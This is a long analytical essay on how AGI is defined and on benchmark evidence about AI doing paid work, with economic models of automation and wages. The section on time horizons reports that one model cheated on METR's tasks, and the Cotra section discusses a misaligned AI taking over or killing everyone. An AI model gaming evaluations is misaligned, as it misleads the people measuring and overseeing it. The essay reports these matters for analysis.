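The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at prediction. It sets a higher standard for AGI, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel members forecast whether most of them will agree that AGI exists, so they also act as judges. A machine as good as the average accountant, lawyer and engineer could replace a great many people and still fail this test. The standard is less clear about how the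 machine may acquire its skills.

The forecasting website Metaculus leaves paid work out of its two main questions. For a "weakly general" AI, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out ambiguous pronouns, do well on the maths section of a US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Its training data can include no more than nine of the entrance exams.

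The stronger question involves a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, exams in dozens of subjects, difficult programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. The weaker question is stricter about sample efficiency because the stronger one has no comparable limits on training.

### Definitions based on a range of abilities

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on how well they perform and how general they are. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and the higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, then the 99th, then outperforming everyone. The paper also rates autonomy separately, so a system can reach a high level without acting on its own.

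The tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. A system therefore needs some adaptability, and reasonably good judgment about when to ask, to count as general. The researchers described what a good set of tests would have to contain but didn't supply one, so nobody can yet say how quickly a Competent AGI would have to learn.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests designed for people to measure ten abilities, including reasoning, perception and memory, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models were strong on knowledge and particularly weak at storing long-term memories.

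This definition includes part of continual learning, but the total score can hide its absence. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%. It would not qualify as AGI under this definition, but its score would make it look closer to AGI than it might seem to an employer who had to explain everything again each morning.

Giving machines tests designed for people is also a problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that such tests were developed to distinguish between people, or to judge whether a person is fit for some role. They can leave out whatever almost everyone can do. An examiner for a truck licence can assume that a human candidate knows why a man is waving a flag beside a closed lane, but would have to check whether a machine does.

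Aguilera Briones similarly argues that although psychologists have a lot of evidence about what their tests measure in people, this doesn't show that an adapted test measures the same ability in a machine. A memory test, for example, may measure something different in a system that can search its notes. This objection applies as much to MIRI's vocational exams. It is weaker against Ng's test, because his judge watches the candidate do the work instead of inferring from an exam that the candidate could do it.

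### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, which she thinks people can easily water down. In early 2026 she disagreed with a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition, partly because the model couldn't yet run a vending machine profitably, let alone Suleyman's shop. She also thinks AI agents do worse on long, open-ended projects partly because they are weak at learning on the job and at long-term memory.

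Cotra proposes a different milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. The AI systems would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, using the chips, power stations, factories and robots that already existed. They would have to repair all of this, mine materials, make new chips, and find substitutes when something ran out. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

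This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still did all the maintenance at power stations, the AI systems might fail even if they could have learned to do it. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own work as soon as they can. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her in substance about the future. She is mainly interested in whether AI could take over the world, and a misaligned AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would eventually shut down too.

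The milestone requires adaptability from the population of systems as a whole, not from each one, since one system might do all the learning and send updates to the rest, as Waymo's engineers do for its cars. However, there would be no human engineers or remote assistants. A system that handles 99% of situations and escalates the rest to a person could be extremely valuable at a bank, but it would have serious problems if there were no people left to handle the rest.

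### Objections to measuring by paid work

Togelius objects that people move on to new work once machines do the old work well. He finds it preposterous to claim that any technology would be better than people at work they invented specifically in response to it. That seems too strong, because a machine that learned new jobs as quickly as people and cost less could take on the new work too. But a machine that could do many of the old jobs and had little adaptability might well fail to keep up.

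The result of a test based on paid work can depend on when the value of the work is measured. ParrotRobot (2025) points out in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that more than half of people in England used to work in agriculture. Machines have taken over much of that work, but nobody would say that farm machines now outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot therefore suggests a stricter reading of OpenAI's definition, under which AI would have to be able to do more than half of the valuable work even after the economy had adjusted to automation.

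Another LessWrong user replied that this could hide enormous changes. Someone in 1800 who asked how much of the 2025 economy was mechanised farming, or top hats, would get a tiny number for each and might conclude that neither would matter much. ParrotRobot answered that if we use today's values, ordinary software could gradually automate half of today's tasks over fifty years, and we would have to call the result AGI.

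In Jones and Tonetti's formula, a machine's share of the economy can shrink as the machine improves. In the earlier example with two tasks, a machine that raises the output of the first from 10 to 1,000 nearly doubles the total. But with competitive prices, the first task's share of the total value falls from 50% to about 1%, because its output has become so cheap. A system could therefore fail to meet a definition based on AI's share of income because it is too productive.

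One way around this is to fix the list of jobs. Aguilera Briones mentions a common forecasting threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. This stops the target from moving, but it lets developers train systems for everything on the list. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of the ancient Greeks, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours. Daedalus's machines would pass a test based on a fixed list of Greek jobs without being able to do any of the work people invented later. Brynjolfsson reports that about 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

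Whether an economic test measures adaptability depends largely on whether its list of jobs is fixed. A system can pass a fixed-list test by doing the listed jobs, even if it can't learn new ones, but if the list changes, the system has to learn the new jobs itself or someone has to keep teaching it.

Economic definitions also mix ability with price. A loan system that costs $20 an hour would be cheaper than a loan officer in Zurich and more expensive than one in Dhaka, even if it made the same decisions in both cities. If competition from machines lowered wages, a system that had been cheap enough to pass could start to fail. Aguilera Briones thinks it's reasonable to combine ability and cost in a forecast about labour, but not to present the result as a direct measure of cognition. A definition could instead count the jobs a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them, but it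 can be hard to know whether a system can do a job until someone deploys it, as Waymo's trouble with floods and roadworks illustrates.

The main reason to use economic definitions anyway is that many people who ask about AGI want to know what will happen to their jobs. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* makes this defense. It responds to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once wrongly believed was released when things burned. The essay largely accepts this criticism of AGI as a scientific idea but argues that AGI makes sense as a product. Word processors aren't a natural category in any scientific theory, but everyone knows roughly what they are, and they took over a lot of work that offices used to pay people to do. AGI would be a product that did the same for a much larger set of tasks.

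This is a good argument for using economic criteria to plan for unemployment. It gives much less reason to call whatever meets those criteria "general intelligence", since a large enough collection of narrow products could also meet them.

### How one system can pass and fail

Aguilera Briones offers a framework for judging whether a definition could serve as a public standard. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

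- whether competent people would agree on who had passed
- whether passing requires breadth
- whether the definition states if the machine must act on its own
- whether it specifies whom or what the machine is compared with
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

The framework also records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who can change it. OpenAI's charter definition gets a partial rating on all five criteria.

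Aguilera Briones then applies several definitions to the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Under a performance-based definition, the claim could hold if the chosen tasks were broad enough. Under an economic definition, it couldn't be settled without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The systems ranked as "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels. They didn't meet the definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors because of gaps such as memory storage, and they didn't qualify under Chollet's approach because their scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still low.

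Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could reply that the stricter definitions set an unreasonable standard for a system that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is an argument for a particular definition, not further evidence about the system.

The ratings are one person's judgments, and nobody has yet checked whether independent raters would agree. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 remove much of the earlier reason for rejecting models as inefficient learners. Brockman predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He named no test that would settle the matter, and OpenAI benefits if people believe him. Under the 2025 contract, a formal declaration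 of AGI would have gone to the independent panel.

### Which definitions require adaptability

| Test or definition | Is adaptability required? |
|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | No, a system can train for each job in advance |
| The reported $100 billion standard | No, only the ability to make profits |
| Full automation of labour | No, each occupation can have its own machine |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unclear, depending on what "every task" includes |
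| Suleyman's test | Unclear, since training in retail might be enough |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Unclear, since it mainly specifies a level of skill |
| Metaculus's stronger question | Unclear, apart from following new assembly instructions |
| Metaculus's weaker question | Yes, but only for one game and one exam |
| Ng's Turing-AGI test | Yes, if the judge chooses unfamiliar work |
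| *Levels of AGI* | Yes, but without an agreed test |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Partly, through reasoning and memory storage |
| Cotra's milestone | Yes, for the AI population as a whole |

The answer to whether automation requires human-level adaptability can change with the test used to define the ability to replace workers. Under Nilsson's test, it depends on how much of each job training can cover. Passing Ng's test with unfamiliar jobs requires some adaptability almost by definition, because a system that can't learn from the judge's training will fail. But an employer with thousands of vacancies for the same common job doesn't need a system that could learn a different one next week. A system could therefore fail Ng's test repeatedly and still replace most of the people who do such jobs.

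## What tests on samples of paid work have found

Ng's test would examine a system on one job over several days. The largest tests researchers have run instead take small samples of work from many jobs and give the system one attempt at each piece. Their results look contradictory. In October 2025, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on nearly half the tasks in one test, while the best system in another failed 97.5% of the projects.

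### Four samples of paid work

The first of these tests, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks that experienced professionals wrote based on their own work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The 1,320 tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and each comes with detailed instructions and any files needed. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two months later, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

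The other test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, games and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the original. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on about six projects, worth $1,720 out of $143,991.

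Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, tested agents on investment banking, consulting and corporate law. They work at Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers. Teams of professionals first acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days, producing about 166 emails, spreadsheets and other files per project. The agent has to find what it needs in these files, and passes a task only if it meets every criterion on an expert's list. Experts who hadn't written the tasks tried 96 of them to check that people could do them, and took an average of 1.4 hours per task.

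*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can complete long tasks on a computer. In one task, the agent files an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to match receipts to bank charges, find an employee's details in an earlier report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks but earned 54.8% of the points when partial progress counted, so it averaged about 43% of the points on the tasks it failed. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

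| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average | 1.8 hours on average (estimated) | 1.6 hours (median) |
| Context supplied | Detailed instructions and files | Client's brief and files | A short request and a large folder | Scattered across programs, sometimes changing |
| Standard for success | Experts rate it at least equal to a professional's work | A reasonable client would accept it | Every criterion met | Whole task completed |
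| Best score when published | 47.6% (October 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) | 20.6% (June 2026) |

All these scores predate the models of autumn 2026, so they are better evidence about what makes work hard for AI than about how much work AI can do now. They also may not be directly comparable with later scores. For example, *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents results aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses maximum reasoning effort and a newer set of tools.

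### Why the same model can do well on one test and badly on another

GPT-5 had a 39% success rate on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. One reason for the gap is that the index includes much more design, audio and video work. Across all the agents tested on the index, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One common problem was videos that were far too short, such as one that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

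Few of these failures involved unusual situations. A freelancer doesn't need to be especially adaptable to notice that a video is too short. Developers could probably fix many of these problems by training models to use video software and check the result. The agents already did well on some logos, sound effects, written reports and interactive charts.

The tests also differ in how much a mistake affects the result. A model can lose a GDPval comparison and still produce something useful. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic. On APEX-Agents, missing one criterion fails the whole task. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but passed only 24.0% of tasks. An OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints, which makes it more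 like one of Wentworth's mortgages, where a single oddity could stop the whole application.

Performance also depends on how much context the model is given. GDPval's instructions often tell the model where to find the data and how to approach the problem. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what information it needed. On OSWorld 2.0, agents did worst when they had to recover or keep track of information they hadn't been given directly.

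GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored only slightly lower on OSWorld 2.0 tasks in which something changed partway through. They earned about 45% of the points on the ten such tasks, compared with about 49% overall. Ten tasks are too few to show much, but the result gives little support to the idea that agents fail as soon as something changes.

Task length seems to be a bigger problem. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Models also did worse on GDPval's longer tasks.

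Workers usually get some feedback before they finish a job. A freelancer can show the client a draft, for example, but on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index the AI has to submit finished work without any feedback. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who can answer questions, though only six tasks focus on whether the agent asks them. None of the four tests measures whether a system does its tenth project for a client better than its first, so a system that learned on the job could get the same score as one that forgot everything after each task.

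### Whether the samples include rare situations

None of these tests uses a random sample of the tasks a worker encounters in a year. GDPval's reviewers looked for representative tasks, but the test leaves out work that relies on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve talking to clients, working in a team or waiting for results to appear.

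Mazeika and colleagues added 40 projects from less common kinds of freelance work, but an unusual type of project is different from an unusual situation in an ordinary job. Someone writing a few representative tasks for a loan officer would probably choose a teacher's mortgage over an unusual case such as a loan to a sawmill.

GDPval's 220 graded tasks include five per occupation, which would usually be too few to include a job's edge cases even if the tasks had been chosen at random. If edge cases made up 10% of a job, five randomly chosen tasks would include none of them 59% of the time. A score of 90% on GDPval would therefore be poor evidence that a model could handle 90% of the situations in any particular job.

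The selection of tasks can also make a test harder than ordinary work. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could see how leading models answered a task and revise the task in response. A low score on such a test may be partly due to the writers looking for the models' weak points.

### How much labour the models would save

GDPval also allows a rough estimate of the labour a model saves if an expert checks all its work. On the 220 graded tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. If the expert redoes every task the model fails, the earlier formula, m + qh, applies. Here m is the checking time divided by the time to do the work, 109/404, or 0.27. GPT-5's success rate was 39%, so q is 0.61, and h is 1 because the expert starts from scratch.

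An expert who checks GPT-5's work and redoes what fails would still do 88% of the original labour, with 27% for checking and 61% for redoing. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a person, but the expert would finish only about 1.12 times as fast as without it. At a success rate of 70.9%, the remaining labour would fall to 56%. Even if the model always succeeded, 27% would remain as long as someone had to check everything this carefully.

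This somewhat understates how useful the models are, since an expert could often correct a weak draft instead of discarding it. But Patwardhan and colleagues also don't count the cost of catastrophic mistakes that get past the check.

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per OSWorld 2.0 task. A person paid $45 an hour would earn the same amount in the 1.6 hours the median task takes, and would normally finish it.

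### Time horizons

METR's figure of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview was a 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR gets it from a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months.

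Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives figures from METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Extending the same curve gives very rough estimates of 18 minutes at 90% and 20 seconds at 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, a bank that wants a system to work unsupervised should care much more about the shorter horizons than about the 12-hour one.

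The longest horizons are also the least certain. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol added to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

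Two independent analyses examined the time horizon trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

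METR doesn't think an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can automate all jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, like recent hires. Someone who knows a company's code may finish the same task much faster. The measure thus leaves out much of the local knowledge that Patel considers so important.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

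Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

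In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Data from real use are valuable because nobody chose the tasks for being easy to grade. But staff may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust a model, which could hide some of its improvement.

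### Whether agents succeed every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Vidgen and colleagues ran every APEX-Agents task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 37% of tasks at least once, but only 13% every time. If it had the same 24% chance of passing every task, it would pass all eight runs of a task only about once in 90,000 sets of eight. So it must be reliable on a small group of tasks and erratic on about a quarter of them, and it must almost always fail the rest.

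This roughly fits the idea of coverage, but the erratic quarter doesn't fit the view that a system either can or can't handle a situation. An employer who saw one successful attempt could easily overestimate how well the system would do next time.

In the Princeton-led study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from average success. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36.

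Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely in general assistance. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested models under changed conditions. Most coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently, which is surprising for a language model. A bank using such a model could therefore have more trouble with an unusually phrased question from a customer than with a new form. However, the changes to tools and formats were fairly mild, so they don't show how a model would handle a new law or an unfamiliar kind of business.

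The results for escalation are mixed. Recent models' confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. But a bank also needs the model to be less confident on the files it will get wrong, and this ability hadn't noticeably improved in general assistance. A model that is 80% confident about every file and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use its confidence to choose which files to send to a person.

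### Running a shop

Longer trials can test whether an agent copes with changing conditions and learns from its mistakes. *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves.

The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claude understood the criticism and announced a plan to end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

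In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better records of stock and customers, and made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. Some of the improvement came from procedures that people added after watching the shopkeeper fail, much as Waymo's engineers do for its cars.

Unusual requests still caused trouble. When an employee proposed buying onions in bulk at a price fixed months in advance, the AI managers supported the idea until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. A human shopkeeper probably wouldn't know that law either, but might have been more suspicious.

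### Doing research

Research is a harder test, since the worker has to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

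The agents, which used Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with less than half their budget spent.

The agents got feedback from AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, so missing information wasn't the main problem. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of changing the research. People who think adaptability is necessary can reasonably cite this, because the agents did little with evidence that their approach was failing. The behavior could also reflect a gap in training, since few training environments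 reward a model for abandoning a week's work and starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

Anthropic's figures about its own research seem very different. In September 2026, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Much AI research also consists of improving a number that a computer can check, which agents do well. An agent could lead many such projects and still be bad at choosing a research question.

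According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an outside investigation by METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, which mainly assisted researchers who remained in control.

Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have exaggerated, but even if they were roughly right, total output could have risen much less because, for example, faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, making one of two equal tasks 12 times as productive raises total output by a factor of only 1.85.

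### Whether scores on work and on new games rise together

If learning ability were what mainly limited AI at work, we would expect a model that got much better at learning new games to also get much better at whole projects. If training on similar work mattered more, project scores could rise without the model getting better at learning new games.

Models could do a lot of work before they did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon on software tasks when it scored 0.5% on the games. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and completed a fifth of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0. The game scores were low partly because the harnesses deleted the models' reasoning, so they understate how well the models could learn. But they suggest that a model can finish work lasting an hour or more without being able to learn these games efficiently under those restrictions.

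It's much less clear whether getting better at the games makes models better at work. GPT-5.5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on both OSWorld 2.0 and ARC-AGI-3, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both game scores were close to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's game score was about five times that of Opus 4.8, yet the two models failed at research in much the same ways. Opus 5 and Astra, whose game scores jumped to 30.2% and 62.7%, would be the most informative models, but the published results for the four work samples came before both.

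Even a full set of scores would be hard to interpret. Newer models have more computing power and more training of every kind, so almost any two abilities will seem to rise together. Outsiders also can't compare project scores with the amount of training on similar work, because that amount is a trade secret.

Models' successes and failures are consistent with training playing an important role. Models do best on code and mathematics, which are easy to grade, and worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other areas, including computer use and self-driving, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons in many of them, but very different horizon lengths. One plausible reading is that general improvements drive much of the growth, while the available training data and feedback affect how far along each area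 is.

Training may work partly by making models more adaptable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Practice on long tasks could have taught models to notice an error and try something else. That would be a modest kind of adaptability, which Barnett and colleagues expect broad training to produce.

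In a related argument about the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues point out that a calculator could replace people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. They think an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have enough general ability to do new jobs too.

The condition about overfitting matters a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on the answers, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other logos, floor plans and animations. To separate the two explanations, someone could train one copy of a base model on projects like these and another on a wide range of unfamiliar games, then test both on kinds of freelance work that neither had practised.

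## Whether adaptability would be enough to automate most work

People replaced by calculators could move to jobs that calculators couldn't do. A machine that learned as readily as a person could presumably learn those jobs too, which is the best reason to believe that human-level adaptability would be enough to automate most paid work. But a machine that can learn a job will replace people only if it also costs less than they do and customers accept it.

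### New work

In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described how the economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machines around 1820. Ricardo had expected machines to benefit everyone by making goods cheaper. Then he realised that they would take over the jobs that created value at the time, and he predicted unemployment and unrest. Imas says Ricardo was right about those jobs but didn't foresee that cheaper goods would leave people with more money for services, which created new jobs. Imas isn't predicting that this will happen again, and he thinks economists are terrible at such forecasts.

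Brynjolfsson's figure that about 60% of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940 comes from research by David Autor and his co-authors. They compared successive lists of the job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify workers and looked for new titles, such as wind turbine technician.

A job with a new title may involve less new learning than the title suggests. Wind turbine technicians use a lot of what electricians already knew, so a system with broad training might need only a few more examples to learn the work. But jobs also change without getting a new title. A loan officer in 1940, for example, had no computer and no credit scores.

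The 60% figure gives a rough idea of how fast a system would have to learn. If new titles replaced old ones at a steady rate from 1940 to 2018, when the study ends, about 1.2% of employment moved into new titles each year. If developers needed five years to collect examples of a new occupation and train a system on them, the system would be unable to do about 6% of work at any time. It could still do most work while learning far more slowly than people do.

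Widespread automation could make new work appear much faster, because many people would be looking for something else to do. If 10% of work were new each year, a system that lagged five years behind would be unable to do about 41% of all work. Most people who still had jobs might be doing this new work.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that people have an advantage in new and more complex tasks, which horses lacked when engines replaced them. They were responding to the worry that machines will replace workers in the same way. If people's advantage comes from learning quickly, they will keep it until machines can learn an unfamiliar task as fast, as well and as cheaply as they can. Machines could then take over a new occupation before most people had finished training for it.

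People might run out of new work even sooner. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing they require, so machines take over harder tasks as computing gets cheaper. If there is a limit to how hard people's tasks can get, machines eventually do all of them, even if they never learn quickly.

The new-tasks argument implies that adaptability matters much more over several decades than over the next few years. The claim that AI needs human-level adaptability to do today's work requires a different argument, such as Patel's point about tasks specific to a single laboratory.

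### Competence and coordination

A machine that is about as good as an average person at everything, including learning, might still put nobody out of work. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, that AI will transform the economy only when it crosses certain thresholds, which depend on how well AI systems work together as well as on their individual skills.

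The model behind the essay is in a longer paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). It begins with an imaginary economy of 14 people. Six are coders, who have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing. Six are writers, with the opposite skills. The other two are coordinators, who have a skill of 1 at both tasks but help everyone else work together. Firms need both coding and writing, so a firm's *competence* depends on its workers' average skill at each, a and b:

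competence = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A coder on her own has a competence of 1.8 because she writes poorly. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this *mosaic intelligence*. An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would be more competent than any of these people alone, but less so than the team.

*Coordination*, c, determines how large a firm can usefully get. In a firm with m workers, each worker produces:

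competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term rises as workers divide up the work, but it soon levels off. If c is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. Output per worker is highest when m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. For coders and writers, c is 0.75, so the best firm size is six people. If c were 0.99, it would be 174. If c is above 1, a larger firm is always more productive. Imas and colleagues call an AI with this much coordination *supercooperative*.

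They then add a *minimal AGI*, an AI that is roughly as capable as people but not better than the best of them. Its competence (1.69) and coordination (0.78) are the averages for the 14 people in the example, and firms can run any number of copies for 1 unit of money each. The best size for an AI-only firm is about seven copies. The formula then gives about 4.9 units of output per copy, so each unit costs about 0.20 to make.

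Output sold for 0.30 before the AI arrived, and competition pushes the price down to the AI's cost. All 14 people keep their jobs, but wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators.

Wages can fall this far because people were earning much more than the 0.25 they could get by staying out of these firms. Employers had to pay well for scarce skills, and copies of the AI make those skills less scarce. This is why Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. On this view, steady employment is weak evidence that AI isn't affecting workers.

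Wages are a much weaker warning of job losses when people already earn close to the least they would accept. In another version of the example, people can earn 1 elsewhere, and a copy of the AI also costs 1. The AI has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and its coordination, c, gradually improves. The human teams produce 13.8 units per person. By the formula, each copy produces about 12.2 units when c is 0.80, and about as much as a person when c reaches 0.85. Around that point, all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs.

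The table gives the results for more capable AI when people can get only 0.25 elsewhere. The specialists are the coders and writers.

| Kind of AI | Best size of an AI-only firm | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | About seven copies | Everyone works, for lower wages |
| *Supercompetent* (better than everyone at both tasks) | About seven copies | Coordinators earn more than specialists, 0.48 against 0.39 |
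| Supercooperative | As large as the market allows | Specialists keep working, but some coordinators don't |
| Superintelligent (better than everyone at everything, and supercooperative) | As large as the market allows | Specialists keep working, but coordinators don't |

Even when a superintelligent AI is available, a much less productive person can still be worth hiring, because a copy of the AI costs 1 and a person will work for as little as 0.25. Imas and colleagues stress that this describes an AI that has only just become superintelligent. They don't consider what happens to human jobs if it keeps improving.

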